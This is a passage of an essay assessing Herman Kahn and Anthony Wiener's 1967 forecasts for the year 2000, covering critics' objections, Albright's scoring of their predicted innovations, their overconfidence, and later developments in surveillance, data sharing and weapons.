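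New technologies make this harder, as a numerical version of Wiener's 1970 remark shows. If every 20 years some invention adds a new risk of 1 per cent a year, and each of these risks then halves every 20 years, the combined risk settles between 1 and 2 per cent a year. Disaster therefore becomes almost certain in the end, even though people keep getting better at controlling every danger they know about.

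Kahn and colleagues' examples of falling risks were mostly pollution and genetic damage, which better medicine and cleaner industry can plausibly reduce. But they thought that doomsday, if it came, would probably come through politics or bureaucratic mistakes associated with war. It is not obvious that economic growth would prevent those, so the risk of nuclear war may not fall in the same way. They suggested that people might one day live in independent colonies across the solar system, where no single disaster could kill everyone, but they thought this was a century or two away.

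### Two critics

Wilbur H. Ferry, who worked at an American think tank called the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, wanted far stronger controls. In a *Saturday Review* essay of March 1968, which Gizmodo quotes at length, he wrote that "technology is the villain". He argued that public authorities usually stepped in only after the damage was almost beyond repair, and pointed to ruined lakes and "armless and legless babies". The babies were victims of thalidomide, a drug that doctors had prescribed for morning sickness. Ferry thought the US Constitution didn't allow the necessary controls, so he wanted to change it.

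Wiener and Kahn agreed with much of his diagnosis, including that governments noticed hazards late, and they gave government special responsibility for pollution. They disagreed with him about law because they expected many specific rules to be wrong. The later book adds a good reason for hesitation, because requiring every new product to be justified will keep out some useful ones like aspirin along with harmful ones like thalidomide. But Kahn and colleagues' favourite examples leave out cases like thalidomide.

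Ferry also argued that technology gave its administrators the kind of arbitrary power that the founders of the United States had tried to break up. Kahn and Wiener answered this argument less well. They listed the same danger, and they came close to a legal remedy when they described a man in New York who cannot get a mortgage because a book club in California once alleged that he hadn't paid his bills, and who has no way to confront his accusers. They called this a failure of due process, which suggests that the cure lies in legal rights as well as foresight. But they did not say who should have the authority to refuse a new technology, which was Ferry's main question.

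The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan and his co-author Nevitt (1972) wrote in *Take Today* that the projections in *The Year 2000* had "no human content whatever" and called them signs of ignorance and insensibility. They wanted humanists to turn such figures into "creative social dialogue".

McLuhan and Nevitt's complaint would be unfair to the 1968 essay. In it, Wiener and Kahn wrote about privacy as something valuable in its own right, and about John Maynard Keynes's dread of what ordinary people would do once they no longer had to struggle for a living. They also described the "cruel psychological bind" of poor people who are working their way into the middle class just as its children learn to despise it. The complaint has more force against the 1976 book. Kahn and colleagues asked in that book why people accept deaths from nuclear testing when nobody can name the victims. But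 instead of asking Americans about road deaths, they took the existing speed limits as evidence that most preferred 50,000 deaths a year to driving slowly.

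## How well have their forecasts and warnings held up?

Kahn and Wiener forecast a hundred innovations by the end of the twentieth century, and that deadline makes them the easiest part of the work to check. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that fewer than half had arrived on time.

### Albright's test

Albright recruited eight experts from industry and universities, who independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "Not Yet", and a 4 meant "just wrong". A 5 was for forecasts that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. According to Muehlhauser, about 45 per cent met this standard.

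This rule is strict enough that a forecast can fail even when seven of the eight judges think the innovation has arrived. If seven say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. Each "Not Yet" needs a "Bingo" to cancel it out, and judges are unlikely to call an unsurprising prediction remarkable. The true share of innovations that arrived may therefore be somewhat higher than 45 per cent. Muehlhauser concedes that averaging ratings of this kind is technically improper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

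The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation. The other two were nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and cheap, reasonably effective missile defence.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were correct, while every other field scored below about 50 per cent. He thought this was because computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so. The economist John Kay had noticed the same split before the deadline. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he wrote that the Hudson Institute had expected far more change than happened in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, and that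 such a forecaster would have expected too little only in electronics. Some of the failures had little to do with engineering. Kay observed, for example, that automated grocery stores were feasible but people didn't want them.

### Were they overconfident?

In the book, Kahn and Wiener wrote that responsible opinion could support a "great likelihood" of each of the hundred innovations arriving before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. For comparison, he cites research showing that when untrained people say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to general knowledge questions, they are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

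He also considers a milder reading, that Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a "great likelihood" of arriving, or roughly 65 to 90 per cent. But 65 per cent of 90 is still about 59, well above 45.

Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83 per cent, so he reasons that they must have thought each of the first hundred innovations more likely than that. This relies heavily on a loose phrase, since the 25 could be less likely as a group without each being less likely than all of the first hundred. However, Kahn and Wiener also wrote in *Daedalus* that innovation would "almost certainly occur" in all one hundred areas, which supports his reading.

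It is harder to say whether 45 per cent is a bad score because, as Muehlhauser points out, there is no baseline, such as a 1967 poll of other experts on the same innovations. The nearest substitute is Wise's 1976 study of older forecasts, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*. It compared Americans' predictions with what had happened since and found that less than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else. The two studies used different methods, but together they suggest that Kahn and Wiener were about as accurate as most forecasters and much too sure of themselves.

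Vague wording also makes some of the forecasts hard to judge. Albright's judges largely agreed about satellite broadcasts to homes but disagreed about entries such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Kahn and Wiener wrote that the book did not try to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but it also contains plain predictions. For example, they suspected that power companies in the 1980s and 1990s would widely build fast-breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. Only a few countries built any.

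A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that Kahn and Wiener did not explain how they had chosen the inventions they predicted. The reviewer accepted that even the most far-fetched might be right, but said that without an explanation the predictions had only "amusement value". The reviewer exempted their projections of population and national income, because readers could follow the reasoning behind them. Albright's results partly support this criticism, since the forecasts did best in the field where a forecaster could have pointed to a steady trend and a reason for it to continue.

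### Nisbet's objection to trends

The sociologist Robert Nisbet thought that trends were a poor guide to the future even when forecasters explained them. In *The Year 2000 and All That*, Nisbet (1968) argued that a trend is a pattern that historians pick out afterwards. In his view, events follow one another in time but do not grow out of one another as a plant grows from a seed. Forecasters could safely predict that schools and families would still exist. But important change came from random events and from exceptional people, whom he called the Genius, the Prophet and the Maniac, and no institute could predict either.

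Kahn and Wiener had already conceded part of this. They deliberately left major shocks out of their surprise-free projection, though they expected shocks to happen. The disagreement is over whether anything important can be forecast without including such shocks.

Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free forecast of 6.4 billion people in 2000 was about 5 per cent too high; the actual population was about 6.1 billion. Extending the trend of the 1960s would have given a figure 18 per cent too high. They were also close on China and India, but they expected 320 million Americans, and the 2000 census counted 281 million.

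Their political forecasts held up much worse. The Standard World for 2000 still contained the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. The eight variations would not have helped much, because all of them assumed that the ten major powers, including the Soviet Union, would develop more or less as projected, even though two included an "eroded Communist movement". Kahn and Wiener also excluded a China growing by 10 per cent a year, because that would have been a surprise. After Deng Xiaoping began his reforms in 1978, the Chinese economy grew at close to that rate for three decades. It is hard to explain either the Soviet collapse or the Chinese boom without mentioning particular leaders, as Nisbet would have expected.

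Nisbet went too far, though, in holding that no change worth studying happens without such people or accidents. Albright describes how the trend in computing sustained itself. Falling costs made it cheaper to experiment, so more people learned the technology and contributed to it, and their work improved capabilities and lowered costs further. This feedback is the kind of cause that Nisbet said trends lacked. Forecasters should therefore ask what keeps a trend going before extending it.

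A scenario can also be useful even if it never comes true. In the late 1960s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted Kahn's method of writing several plausible futures. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*, the method led the company to consider an interruption in Middle Eastern oil and to diversify its supplies before the 1973–74 embargo. This is one well-known success, and companies that prepared for the wrong crisis have had less reason to publicize their experience.

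### Why a warning needs a different test

Albright scored whether innovations arrived, which is a poor test of warnings about them because an innovation can arrive without the harm that people feared. Automation spread through factories and offices, but the "leisure society" that Bell and others expected from it did not follow, according to The Wilson Quarterly, and neither did the catastrophe of idle Americans that worried Kahn. Wise found that predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, so a forecaster with a good record on inventions may still have a poor one on dangers.

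A warning can also help prevent the harm it describes. Ten harms might each have an 80 per cent chance of happening if nobody acts. If governments heed warnings about all ten and cut each chance to 10 per cent, on average only one will happen. Someone who counted outcomes would then call nine of the warnings false, although all ten were sound.

Kahn and Wiener's forecast of nuclear excavation may have failed partly because people shared the concern behind their warning. The US government spent years testing the idea as Project Plowshare and gave it up in the 1970s, partly because of public worry about fallout. The forecast was one of the four worst-rated in Albright's assessment, so it counts heavily against Kahn and Wiener as forecasters, but they had also marked it as controversial.

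This argument is easy to abuse, because anyone who warned of a disaster that never happened can claim to have prevented it. To deserve credit, a warning should have reached people who then acted on it. Arthur Miller and other critics of the National Data Center have a fairly good claim to credit, since they campaigned against a particular project and the government never built it. Kahn and Wiener have a much weaker claim for their one-line entries.

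In *Daedalus*, Iklé proposed a better standard for predictions meant to help people choose, which he called "guiding predictions". By this standard, one set of predictions is better than another if people who followed it would end up with a future they liked more. He admitted that this is difficult to apply even in hindsight, since someone who buys a Ford after tossing a coin will never know how they would have liked the Chrysler.

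Some warnings are specific enough to check. At the Commission's first meeting, the oceanographer Roger Revelle said that by 2000 the air would contain about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide than in 1900. The concentration rose by almost exactly 25 per cent, from roughly 296 parts per million to 370. Revelle was less sure about the effect on temperature and gave a range from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees. The warming by 2000 was near the bottom of that range. Kahn and Wiener's own mention of carbon dioxide was too vague to test.

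Kahn and Wiener's advice also depended on governments having someone to do the forecasting. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment for more than two decades, but closed it in 1995. The Wilson Quarterly attributes the closure to suspicions that the office's studies had a liberal bias and that its real business was "technology arrestment".

### Linked records

The question of government records remained open after the National Data Center's defeat. In 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies may share their records about people, though with many exceptions. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which told agencies to give designated officials access to their unclassified records and to make those records easier to share and consolidate. The order fits the "automatic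 interconnection" of records in item 29 on Kahn and Wiener's list, though it is not evidence that anyone has misused the records.

Kahn and Wiener worried about companies as well as governments, but they missed how much companies would learn from devices people bought for themselves. Item 81 on their list was a personal pager, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", and item 84 was a home computer that could communicate with the outside world. They put both among the last fifty entries, outside the group they called controversial. A mobile phone gives its network the owner's rough location all day, and many apps send advertisers more than that. In 1967 it would have been hard to guess that advertising would pay for so much of this, or that people would willingly carry the equipment.

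### Surveillance and the companies that supply it

Kahn and Wiener's fear of pervasive monitoring has held up well. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk from telephone companies. The companies already kept these records for billing, so the government did not need to build most of the system itself.

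A more recent dispute concerns what a supplier may refuse to do. Anthropic, an American AI company, asked the Pentagon to promise not to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

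The dispute is about what the Pentagon is allowed to do, and is not evidence that the Pentagon has used Claude to watch Americans. Kahn and Wiener's phrase "excessive governmental or private power" covers both sides' concerns, since Anthropic wanted limits on the government and the government objected to the company's control over its product. But they treated governmental and private power as separate dangers, and did not discuss what should happen when a private company tries to restrain a government, or who should decide between them.

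### Weapons

Kahn and Wiener's worst fears about weapons have not come true so far. No great powers have fought a nuclear war, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, compared with five declared nuclear powers in 1967. Governments helped limit the spread by opening the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, although nobody can say how many countries would have built the bomb without it.

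The warning about simple chemical and biological weapons was partly right. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, made the nerve agent sarin without a state's resources. In 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. But the sect was rich and employed trained scientists, and its attempts at biological weapons failed, so the methods were not yet "very simple".

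Kahn and Wiener did not foresee weapons that choose their own targets. The robots on their list are machines "slaved" to humans (item 55). They worried about decisions too far-reaching to trust to anyone's judgement, but assumed that people would still make them.

They were also too hopeful about treaties. In *Daedalus* they expected the world to largely achieve arms control in the first third of the twenty-first century. On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.
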